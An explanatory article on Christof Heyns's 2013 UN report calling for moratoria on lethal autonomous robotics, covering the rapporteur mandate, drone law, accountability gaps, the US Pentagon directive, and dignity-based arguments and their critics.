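# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics

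## The UN mandate on unlawful killings and its first warning about robotic weapons

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, sent his annual *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. The report covered weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns called them "lethal autonomous robotics" and asked states to adopt moratoria on them until there were agreed rules. The report led to states' first debate on such weapons in an international forum.

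A special rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the Council appoints to examine one human rights subject or country. Heyns's office, which UN documents call a mandate, covered unlawful killing and had no specific responsibility for weapons. Its holders took up the subject of robots largely through their work on drones. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, raised the issue of robotic weapons with the UN General Assembly in 2010.

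### What the office can do

The UN Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, created the mandate in 1982, after a decade of mass killings in several parts of the world, including those by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. *Alston and Heyns on Unlawful Killings* (Alston, Heyns and colleagues, 2020) collects twelve years of the office's work. Its *Historical Introduction* records that 33 states voted in favour, the Soviet Union voted against and 8 states abstained. The Soviet delegate agreed that executions without trial were inadmissible but saw no need for another special rapporteur.

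The first holder, Amos Wako of Kenya, had authority only to write a general report on how widespread such killings were. When he began to report on particular countries, the Commission decided he had exceeded his mandate. In 1984 it gave him the power to examine situations and respond to information about them, including when an execution was imminent. The next holders were Bacre Waly Ndiaye, Asma Jahangir, Alston (2004–2010), Heyns (2010–2016) and Agnès Callamard. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) listed Morris Tidball-Binz as the holder in June 2026.

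Holders of the mandate serve three-year terms, renewable once, and mostly work part-time. They write to governments about alleged violations, visit countries, and report to the Council in Geneva and the General Assembly in New York. They cannot compel a government to reply, and they need its consent for an official visit.

Their conclusions also cannot bind a state. The *Historical Introduction* nonetheless argues against simply calling them "non-binding", because the weight of a rapporteur's view depends on the expert's standing, the quality of the legal reasoning and the use that others make of it. In 2010, for example, Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected the view of two rapporteurs, Jahangir and Alston, on mandatory death sentences for drug crimes, but weighed it as the teaching of highly qualified legal scholars, which international law recognises as a source. Political results have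 also varied. After Alston called on Kenya's attorney-general to resign in 2009, the African states on the Council demanded an end to his mandate. The attempt failed only once Kenya's prime minister had flown to Geneva and accepted most of the recommendations. In the Philippines, Alston reported a drastic fall in killings of leftist activists two years after his visit. These examples suggest that rapporteurs exert influence through publicity, legal argument and access to senior officials, though they are the rapporteurs' own accounts.

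### Why a weapon can fall within it

In September 2013, Heyns explained how his mandate relates to war in a second *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which was addressed to the General Assembly and dealt with armed drones. The Council had asked him to examine unlawful killings "in all circumstances and for whatever reason", and its resolution mentioned both war crimes and the Geneva Conventions. UN principles of 1989 also rule out war as an excuse for arbitrary killing. Since arbitrary killing is unlawful in both peace and war, the mandate covers weapons that make it more likely in either.

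The mandate had also dealt with drones before. In November 2002 a missile, allegedly from an American Predator drone, killed six men in a car in Yemen, and Jahangir wrote to the United States to ask how the strike was consistent with international law. The 2020 collection's chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* traces the mandate's work on drones to that letter.

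Whether a killing is arbitrary depends on which law governs it. Human rights law, which protects individuals against states, applies at all times. It allows officials to kill intentionally only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Heyns cited *McCann*, a case in which British agents shot members of the Provisional IRA in Gibraltar. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because the agents could have arrested them on arrival.

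Humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies only in armed conflict and allows much more. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters who threaten nobody at that moment. They must still respect distinction, which means attacks may be aimed at fighters and military objects but never at civilians. They must also respect proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Human rights law still applies in wartime, but the International Court of Justice has held that humanitarian law then determines which killings are arbitrary.

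In his April report, Heyns adopted the definition used by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. When a human is "in the loop", as with an armed drone, a person picks the target and decides to fire. A human "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it. Heyns doubted how useful that override would be, because a machine may decide within nanoseconds, using information that its supervisor cannot practically see. When a human is "out of the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets alone, although people still set its goals and switch it on.

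Heyns also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous system can operate in an open and changing setting, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. Calling a system autonomous does not imply that it has free will or moral agency.

### Alston's warning of August 2010

Alston devoted about half of his last report to the General Assembly, *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), to robotic weapons. Almost nobody in the human rights field had looked at them. Alston thought this understandable because most of the information was in military research establishments and specialist journals, few human rights experts could follow it, and the subject seemed like science fiction. He added that rich countries would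 develop the weapons, while much of the harm would fall on poor countries.

Alston supported his case for urgency with figures on the growth of military robotics. The United States had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft systems in 2000 and more than 6,000 in 2008. Its deployed unmanned ground vehicles increased from fewer than 100 in 2001 to nearly 4,400 by 2007. These counts include unarmed machines for tasks such as surveillance and bomb disposal, so they give little indication of how many could kill. According to Alston, no armed robot that was more than semi-automated had yet attacked a target. American and British military representatives expected people to keep deciding whether to fire.

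Two border installations suggested to Alston that the step to weapons that fire without human control might be short. From about 2007 Israel mounted remote-controlled machine guns on watchtowers every few hundred yards along the Gaza border. Sensors detected a possible target and sent the data to a command centre, where a soldier tracked the person and fired. According to press accounts, dozens of alleged terrorists were shot this way. In March 2010 the guns killed one person and injured four, and reporters could not establish whether they were farmers or gunmen. Israel planned to move eventually to a "closed loop" with no human intervention. In July 2010 South Korea began trials of an armed sentry tower, the SGR-1, in the demilitarized zone. It detected intruders by heat and motion and alerted an operator, who decided whether to shoot, but according to media reports it could also fire by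 itself. Alston relied on journalism for most of this information, and he reported no case in either place of a machine killing someone without a human decision to fire.

Alston did not treat the technology as bad in itself. Robots have no need to protect themselves, so they might use force more sparingly than frightened or vengeful soldiers, and they could record what they did. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, believed that engineers could program them to obey humanitarian law. Others replied that applying the law requires values and judgement that no program can copy. Alston left that dispute open and asked who would make sure that the hoped-for benefits were built into actual designs.

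He worried about who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, and asked whether the blame would lie with the programmer, the officer who approved the program, the commander, the soldier who could have stepped in and did not, the manufacturer or the government. He also asked how much supervision would make a person answerable. He saw little difficulty with remote control, since a human makes the final decision. But he found the existing rules harder to apply the more the machine did, and harder still if it kept no record for investigators. He concluded that a weapon, however automated, must not hinder a state's ability to investigate wrongful conduct.

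Alston had a more practical concern about testing. Experts admitted that few robotic systems in the field had undergone rigorous or standardised trials, and the Pentagon acknowledged in a planning document that the United States had rushed some into Iraq and Afghanistan before the usual arrangements for reliability were in place, to save soldiers' lives. Human supervision offered limited reassurance. Alston cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once, while developers were planning swarms under a single operator. He took the figure from a magazine article by the military analyst P. W. Singer and gave no detail of the experiments, so it supports general caution better than it supports a precise limit on how many aircraft one person can control.

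Another obstacle was that armed forces, companies and academics all used "autonomous" differently. Without a shared definition, even two holders of the mandate disagreed on how to classify Israel's Harpy drone. Alston placed it among weapons for which a human chooses the target and fires. Three years later, Heyns listed it as a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters.

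Alston asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of state representatives, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group would consider how to ensure that robotic weapons met safety standards at least as good as those of comparable manned systems, were tested before deployment, and carried recording equipment to allow investigations. It could also consider what Alston called the "fundamental question" of whether states should ever allow lethal force to be fully automated. He did not ask states to halt anything in the meantime. The group's main purpose was to shape the technology so that it would help people comply with the law, and that purpose assumed development would continue.

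The request was still outstanding in April 2013, when Heyns repeated it and added the call for moratoria. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of humanitarian law, acted sooner. It announced in 2010 that it would address autonomous weapons, and in 2011 it urged states to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before developing or deploying them. The *Historical Introduction* counts this as an example of the mandate's influence, but the only evidence it offers is that one event soon followed the other.

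### Heyns and the law on drones

Heyns took over the mandate in 2010. He had directed the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria from 1999 to 2006 and been dean of the university's law faculty from 2007 to 2010, according to the centre's *Christof Heyns In Memoriam*. He also belonged to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' working group on the death penalty and unlawful killings. His UN work involved technology from the start. In November 2010 the British broadcaster Channel 4 gave him a five-minute video that appeared to show Sri Lankan soldiers executing Tamil prisoners. According to Aronson, in *Science, technology, and human rights*, Heyns had forensic, ballistics and video experts examine it, concluded that it was authentic and asked Sri Lanka to reopen its investigation.

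Heyns sat on the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, from 2017. South Africa did not renominate him, as CGLJ's *States Elect Nine Members to the UN Human Rights Committee* (2020) reported, and his term ended in December 2020. He died in March 2021, aged 62.

Heyns's drones report of September 2013 built on Alston (2010), *Study on targeted killings*, which went to the Council in May 2010. Alston argued that a missile fired from a drone was legally no different from one fired from a helicopter. He warned that because drones made it easy to kill without risk to one's own side, officials would be tempted to interpret the limits on targeting too loosely. His strongest criticism was of the secrecy of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He told the Council that intelligence agencies "have no place in running programs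 that kill people in other countries" (quoted in NYU Law's *Philip Alston files final reports as special rapporteur to the United Nations*). By August 2010 the United States had given no substantive reply, and Israel and Russia had ignored the study.

Heyns returned to this subject with a fuller legal framework. He argued that a drone strike must satisfy human rights law, humanitarian law where an armed conflict exists, and the rules on force between states. Complying with one set of rules does not excuse breaching another.

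The right to life comes first, and human rights law applies by default. To use the looser rules of war, a government must show that it faces an organised armed group and that the violence has reached a certain intensity. Isolated drone strikes alone were unlikely to reach that intensity. Heyns questioned whether the groups calling themselves al-Qaida had enough common command to be one party to a worldwide conflict. Outside armed conflict, the premeditated killing of a chosen person would generally be unlawful.

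Distance posed a harder problem, because human rights treaties normally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and a drone can kill someone whom the state neither holds in custody nor governs. Earlier decisions conflicted. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had found Cuba responsible for shooting down two private planes in international airspace, but the European Court of Human Rights had held that people killed in NATO's bombing of a Serbian radio station were outside the attackers' jurisdiction. Heyns observed that later judgments had narrowed the European ruling. He also argued that, apart from any treaty, the right to life is part of customary law, which binds states wherever they use force.

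Heyns called sovereignty an outer layer of protection, since rules that keep foreign forces out also stop conflicts from spreading. A state may consent to strikes on its territory, but its highest authorities must give that consent in advance, and the state can withdraw it. It cannot consent to violations of human rights law or humanitarian law. A state may claim self-defence only against an armed attack that has occurred or is imminent, not against a threat that might arise later. It should report to the Security Council again for each new country in which it uses force.

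Heyns treated transparency as a legal duty because none of these rules can work if nobody knows what happened. He asked states to publish the legal basis for their strikes, their targeting criteria, civilian casualties and the results of investigations. He also said that drone operators should not answer to institutions that are unable to disclose their operations, a recommendation that clearly applied to the CIA.

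Heyns proposed no new treaty on drones. He held that they were not illegal weapons and that the existing legal framework was adequate, but he saw a risk that states would stretch it to fit what drones let them do. He made the point in the subtitle of his commentary for the website Just Security, *Report to the General Assembly on Armed Drones*, writing that drones should follow the law, "not the other way around". Some of the law he restated was unsettled, however. The Red Cross had argued that forces should not kill an enemy when there is manifestly no need for lethal force. Critics such as the military lawyer Michael Schmitt objected that states had already weighed necessity when they agreed that combatants are lawful targets. Heyns thought it too early to say which view would prevail, and asked states to capture people rather than kill them where feasible, whether or not they accepted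 a legal obligation to do so.

Heyns's confidence in existing law did not extend to autonomous weapons. He noted that the broad agreement that drones are not illegal in themselves did not cover lethal autonomous robots. With a drone, a person still chooses whom to kill. Heyns had written in April that it was widely accepted that states needed some form of control, beyond the general standards of international law, for machines that would make that choice themselves.

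## The 2013 report's case, its call for moratoria and its critics

In April 2013, according to Heyns, no state had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, and governments able to build them said they did not currently envisage using them. He gave those assurances little weight because armed forces had at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then dropped that restraint once they saw the advantage of attacking with them. He also drew on David Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to regulate it well, and that once it exists, vested interests may block regulation. In paragraph 33 Heyns therefore called for a pause while states could still agree on one.

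Heyns still expected strong pressure to remove the human operator, even from drones that already work well. Machines react faster than people, and remote control adds a delay while signals travel around the world. An autonomous weapon can also keep fighting after it loses contact with its base.

### Whether machines can obey the laws of war

Under paragraph 63 of the report, states should prohibit autonomous weapons if the weapons cannot comply with humanitarian law. Supporters of the weapons answered that nobody should demand perfection, and that the weapons should be compared with the soldiers who would otherwise make the decisions, since soldiers also make mistakes.

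Distinction requires a machine to recognise who is a lawful target. Heyns thought that existing sensors were inadequate and that programmers would struggle to turn the legal definition of a civilian into code. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are no longer lawful targets, but a robot might not detect either condition. Distinction is even harder in insurgencies, because fighters often wear no uniform and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A soldier therefore has to judge people by their conduct and apparent intentions.

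Proportionality means weighing civilian harm against military advantage, though the two have no common unit. The advantage also keeps changing. A bridge may matter a great deal while enemy tanks are approaching it and very little an hour later. Lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense" and the "reasonable military commander", and Heyns left open whether anyone could ever program such standards.

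Heyns accepted much of the case for the weapons. Like Alston, he agreed that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, and he added that they would not rape. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once to save his own life, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only after someone fires at it. Heyns borrowed P. W. Singer's phrase for this, that a robot "can shoot second". He noted in paragraph 65 that states might even have a duty to use robots if they proved to follow the law better than people. Some human rights groups had already argued that forces with precision bombs should use them rather than cruder ones.

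According to paragraph 74, a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Heyns concluded that compliance was possible in some circumstances, especially if the systems were used alongside human soldiers, and asked whether states could sort situations into permitted and prohibited ones. Some experts suggested that commanders should judge proportionality, at least at first, and leave other tasks to the machine.

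Arkin, the roboticist whom Alston had cited in 2010, proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks a robot's decision to fire against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the shot if it finds a violation. But the governor depends on the information it receives. If the sensors have classified a farmer's pipe as a rifle, the rule against shooting civilians will not stop the shot. Arkin's design therefore offers more protection against deliberate abuse than against mistaken identity, which was the harder problem in Heyns's example.

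Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), which appeared before Heyns's report, raised legal objections to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. Schmitt argued that the critics had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. A machine that cannot recognise civilians may still be lawful in an empty desert or on the high seas, where it will not meet any, but a commander who sends it into a town breaks the law. Paragraph 74 of Heyns's report comes close to this view, since it also makes legality depend on the setting. But Schmitt trusted existing law to separate the lawful uses from the unlawful ones, while Heyns wanted states to agree on rules before anyone deployed the weapons.

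### Who answers for an unlawful killing

If an autonomous vehicle guarding an ammunition depot shot a farmer carrying a length of pipe, punishing the vehicle would make no sense, because it has no moral agency. Heyns considered which people might be held responsible instead.

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, since commanders already answer for human subordinates. But they are criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known it was planned and did nothing to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. The vehicle planned no crime, and if it had passed its tests, the commander had no warning. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand the software well enough to deserve criminal liability.

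The programmer wrote one part of a system that many people built, and probably none of them understood how all the parts would interact. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that any of them foresaw the farmer's death. The manufacturer might have to pay under strict product liability, which requires no proof of fault, but courts had hardly applied such laws to robots. The farmer's family would also have to sue in a foreign country, which such families often can't afford.

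The state is easier to hold responsible because international law attributes the conduct of its armed forces to it. Heyns therefore suggested relying more on state responsibility. This could bring the family compensation, but it would not punish any individual, and he considered individual accountability part of what deters war crimes.

If none of these candidates can be held responsible, the law has a responsibility gap. Heyns wrote in paragraph 80 that a weapon should count as unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He cited writers on the ethics of robots for this, not a treaty or a court judgment, so it was a proposal about what the law should say.

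He also suggested ways to close the gap in responsibility. States could name a responsible person before each deployment, an idea he took from Arkin. They could install recording devices and review the footage of every killing, whoever the victim was. They could also divide responsibility among several people or amend the rules on commanders. In the farmer's case, a recording would show what the sensors detected, and a named officer would have to answer for the decision to post the vehicle there. But being named in advance does not make an officer guilty. Criminal courts would still look for intent or recklessness, and a scheme that ignored both could make the officer a scapegoat.

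Schmitt denied that a gap exists, because a person decides to use the weapon in a particular place against a particular kind of target, and that person can commit a crime by choosing recklessly. The Pentagon takes the same position. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes its statement that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. This argument covers the case in which the officer knew that the vehicle mistook pipes for rifles, but it helps little when everyone took reasonable care and the machine still killed the farmer. Ordinary missiles also go astray without anyone being guilty of a crime, so the two sides disagree about whether the farmer's death resembles such an accident. Schmitt's side sees the death as a malfunction, while Heyns thought the machine had made a decision that the law expects a responsible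 person to make.

### Whether war would become easier to start

Besides law, war is restrained by people's fear of dying, losing relatives and killing. Heyns argued in paragraphs 57 and 58 that autonomous weapons would weaken all three fears on the side that owned them. The public might lose interest, and going to war could become a mainly financial or diplomatic decision. Governments often present unmanned weapons as a cheaper alternative to sending troops. Heyns replied that if the public would not support sending troops, the real alternative might be not to fight.

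Heyns added in paragraph 61 that even if each conflict killed fewer people, the total number of deaths could rise. He gave no figures, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a state fights two wars in a decade and each kills 1,000 people, for a total of 2,000 deaths. With autonomous weapons, each war kills only 600 people, but the state fights four wars, and 2,400 people die. With this 40 per cent fall in deaths per war, the total rises if the number of wars grows by more than two-thirds. Nobody knew whether the number of wars would grow, or by how much. The argument therefore shows only that supporters cannot prove the weapons save lives by counting deaths in a single war.

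Heyns also expected the danger to shift, at least at first, mainly to the fighters and civilians of the side without the machines. If that side could find no soldiers to attack, it might attack the other state's civilians instead, which would encourage reprisals and terrorism.

In *Law and ethics for robot soldiers* (2012), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman discussed the objection that if it is wrong to make war safer for one's own side, then precision bombs, high-altitude aircraft and almost anything else that protects soldiers are wrong too. Heyns answered in paragraph 60 that reducing soldiers' risk differs from removing it. He doubted that "war" was still the right word for what he called one-sided killing, in which one side risks only money.

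That answer has a weakness. Heyns himself expected autonomous weapons to work mostly alongside human soldiers, at least initially, and those soldiers would still be in danger. Drone crews far from the battlefield already face almost no danger, which Heyns acknowledged by describing autonomous weapons as the extreme form of a problem that drones had begun. His argument is therefore strongest against a force made up entirely of machines, and it applies to remote control almost as much as to autonomy. He also expected autonomous weapons to appeal to governments that carry out targeted killings abroad, because the weapons could strike precisely even where no communication links existed.

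### A ban, a moratorium or existing law

Heyns believed that some uses might be lawful, so these arguments did not by themselves support a permanent ban. He also had a separate objection, based on human dignity, that would apply even to a machine that followed every rule. He could join Human Rights Watch in asking for a ban, ask for a temporary halt, or leave the matter to existing law.

Anderson and Waxman argued against a ban. They reasoned that engineers automate weapons one function at a time, so treaty drafters would struggle to define the point at which a weapon becomes forbidden. Much of the technology is also civilian. States that ignored the ban would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it, and everyone would give up machines that might have spared civilians. They preferred to develop standards gradually, starting with the practice of responsible states.

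Heyns accepted part of this reasoning, writing in paragraphs 48 and 101 that clear lines were hard to find and that rules aimed at intent or use might work better than rules aimed at technology. But he drew a different conclusion from gradual development, arguing that if autonomy advances in small steps, states may end up with a dangerous weapon without ever having decided to build it.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result, so the outcome depends on its good faith. Heyns wanted states to disclose at least their procedures, including how they test robotic systems. But a national review considers one weapon at a time and is poorly suited to judging whether autonomous weapons will make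 wars more frequent.

Heyns chose to recommend national moratoria. In paragraph 113, he asks the Human Rights Council to call on all states to stop testing, producing and assembling the weapons, buying them or passing them on, and deploying or using them, until there is an international framework. He describes this list as a minimum. The omission of research looks deliberate, because paragraph 103 lists research and development among the activities that arms treaties can restrict, and paragraph 49 describes the freedom of science as a strong reason not to regulate research and development.

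Heyns was less precise when he presented the report on 30 May 2013. His statement, reproduced by Wittes (2013) in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, calls for a pause in "development and deployment" but does not list testing. Whether the pause covers testing matters because paragraph 109 of the report requires anyone who wants to deploy the weapons to show, with "considerable proof", that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances. Supporters could hardly supply that proof without tests, and the report does not explain how they could do so during a halt that covered testing.

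Weapons already in service posed a similar difficulty. Heyns listed Israel's Harpy as an autonomous weapon system, but he also wrote that nobody had deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. He did not say whether Israel would have to withdraw the Harpy under the moratorium. Anderson and Waxman had predicted that a ban would run into borderline problems of this kind, and a moratorium did not avoid them.

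Heyns asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel to write the framework, with experts in law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. The panel would have a year to review the technology, assess whether existing law was adequate and propose an international approach. Unlike Alston, he wanted states to observe a moratorium while the panel worked.

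### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Heyns wrote in paragraph 108 that the directive imposed "a form of moratorium", because it barred the development and fielding of autonomous weapons unless officials followed certain procedures. He hoped this precedent would help win support for moratoria elsewhere.

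Heyns read too much into the Pentagon's directive, which works more like a licensing procedure than a moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit the weapons. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Under the current version, three senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development, and three must do so again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. "Human judgment" means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that a person must control each shot.

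Outsiders can also learn little from national review, as the directive's history shows. Shortly before the revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The new version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some added design requirements but objected that the waivers and several unclear terms remained. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused later that year to say whether any particular weapon had gone through review. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, as well as notice of any waiver.

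On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, as part of a push to adopt AI faster. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision could weaken testing and human judgement, and so lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would write the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The update was due in early September, but by the start of December the Pentagon did not appear to have published it, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

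### Autonomous weapons in use by late 2026

Some weapons have long attacked objects without a human choosing each target. In 2013 Heyns listed the American Phalanx, which automatically detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft that threaten a ship, and a land-based system that destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds. His main concern was machines that would select people as targets.

The evidence on those is thinner. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. But neither organisation had confirmed that autonomous weapons had been used on a battlefield, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). In November, Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported campaigners'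 unconfirmed allegation that armed forces have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

Heyns was right that early restraint would weaken. American officials have said that competitors may force the United States to develop the weapons, although they have not confirmed having any. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the defense secretary announced the command in September 2026 and that it should begin operating by October 2027. The command will cover drones and other unmanned systems, many of which people control remotely, so its creation does not prove that machines are choosing human targets.

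His predictions about targeted killing and the number of wars are harder to check. Witnesses can see that a drone has struck someone, but they usually can't tell whether a person or the drone's software selected the victim. To find out, investigators would need the kind of onboard records that Heyns suggested requiring as a condition of use.

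## Heyns's arguments from human dignity and policing

Much of Heyns's case against autonomous weapons depended on the risk that they would perform badly. If engineers built a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, that part of the case would no longer apply, and a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. In paragraph 92 of his 2013 United Nations report, Heyns supposed that the weapons could comply with humanitarian law and would save lives on average. He asked whether it would still be wrong to let a machine decide to kill anyone, including enemy fighters. He called this an overriding consideration, because if such killing was inherently wrong, no amount of technical competence could justify it.

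### The human decision to kill

Heyns began with an assumption he found in most legal and moral codes, that people should make any decision to take a life. In sport, machines help judge whether a ball is out, but they do not decide court cases, and legal systems are reluctant even to try people in their absence. He also cited two rules of war. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants "to be commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, which covers cases that the written law leaves open, invokes the principle of humanity. Neither rule settles the question, because the Hague rule concerns which militias and volunteers count as lawful belligerents, and the Martens Clause does not specify who must choose a target.

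Heyns also argued on moral grounds that a person who decides to kill has to take responsibility for the death and may stop to reconsider, whereas a machine has no morality and no life of its own to lose. He therefore feared a gap in moral responsibility, even where a killing was legal and nobody had to stand trial. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had likened such killing to the extermination of vermin, and Heyns added the image of a "mechanized pesticide". He conceded that critics might object to emotive terms such as "killer robots", but thought that nobody could ignore the strength of people's reactions. Those reactions show that many people find the idea repugnant, but they do not explain what is wrong with it.

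He also worried about judging machines by the minimum the law demands of soldiers. Soldiers can be cruel, but some show more mercy than the law requires, and a machine built only to meet that minimum will not. The leaders who founded the United Nations had themselves made the central military decisions of the world wars, and Heyns believed that living with responsibility for killing had helped turn them towards peace.

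### "Can they do it?" and "Should they do it?"

Heyns developed the argument in a book chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016). He wrote that drones had made people physically absent from the battlefield, and that autonomous weapons would make them psychologically absent too.

The following year, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns separated two questions. "Can they do it?" asks whether machines can follow the rules on targeting at least as well as people. Heyns proposed something like a Turing test, in which experts examine the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine carried out. He expected machines to pass in more and more situations. "Should they do it?" asks whether they may hold the power of life and death even if they pass. Heyns answered no, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

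1. A killing is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless a person has deliberated about whether force is necessary in that case.
2. People who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance and in the abstract, without knowing the circumstances in which it will fire.
3. A fully autonomous weapon therefore kills arbitrarily, even when it hits a lawful target.
4. Someone whom the laws of war allow others to kill still has a right to dignity, which includes being treated as an individual.
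5. An algorithm reduces that person to an object to be destroyed.
6. Full autonomy therefore violates both life and dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

Heyns took the requirement of human deliberation from the philosopher Peter Asaro and supported it by comparison with the mandatory death penalty, which some countries impose on everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers regard this as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature has decided the case before a judge can consider the individual. Heyns also cited a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. Germany's Constitutional Court overturned the law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board, even though shooting down the plane might have saved others on the ground.

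War fits this pattern less well than criminal justice does. Humanitarian law lets commanders attack enemy fighters as a category, as Heyns acknowledged, and gunners who shell a trench know nothing about the particular people in it. He replied that the deliberation need not precede every shot, as long as it happens somewhere in the process that leads to the attack. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has deliberated too. That commander differs from the gunners in degree, depending on how long the weapon operates, how far it roams and how much anyone knew about whom it would meet.

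Heyns accepted such a dividing line, which he called "meaningful human control". He imagined an enemy commander in a building that also contained civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a weapon that could enter, identify the commander and attack only him would spare the others. Heyns thought people could keep meaningful control of such a weapon, because a human had identified the target, the space was confined and the attack would follow soon after deployment. He did not object on grounds of dignity to weapons under such control, and thought armed forces might even be obliged to use them. He would still give them up if the risk of misuse elsewhere was too great, as many states had done with anti-personnel landmines. His argument therefore applies only to weapons outside meaningful control, and there is no agreement on where that control ends.

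### Whose dignity is at stake

A target facing a human enemy can hope for mercy, though usually in vain. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler found a crippled Allied bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. Heyns used the case to show that force in war requires both legal permission and a human being willing to use it. With an autonomous weapon, no one has to be willing at that moment, so people whom a soldier might have spared could die.

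Heyns was also concerned about the dignity of the citizens in whose name a state kills. He understood dignity to include making moral choices and answering for the results, which people cannot do if they have handed the choice to a machine. By the same reasoning, a weapon under real human control could increase their dignity by giving them more power over the consequences of their actions.

The legal basis for Heyns's arguments came partly from African human rights law. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly recognises dignity as a right, whereas the European Convention on Human Rights does not, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing. In its General Comment 3 of 2015, the African Commission interpreted the right to life as a right to a "dignified life", and explained that the value of one person's life is tied to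 the value of other people's. The comment also required meaningful human control over any machine that selects human targets. Heyns belonged to the commission's working group on unlawful killings, so the comment is not wholly independent support for his view.

Other scholars have continued Heyns's African approach since his death. In *Examining the jus ad bellum*, Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) started from his 2013 report and used "African freedom values" to examine the division between the law on starting wars, the law on fighting them and human rights law. This draws attention to the societies that might face these weapons as well as to the individual target. Heyns made a related point in 2017, warning that the affront to dignity would be worse if rich countries used robots against poor ones.

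### Critics of the dignity argument

Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supported a ban but doubted that dignity was the best reason for one. The word can mean standing and self-respect, as when people say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, or it can mean the inherent worth that every human being has and nobody can take away. Killing someone with a machine cannot destroy their inherent worth, although it may fail to respect it. If dignity means standing, Heyns would have to show that being killed by a machine is more degrading than being killed by a soldier.

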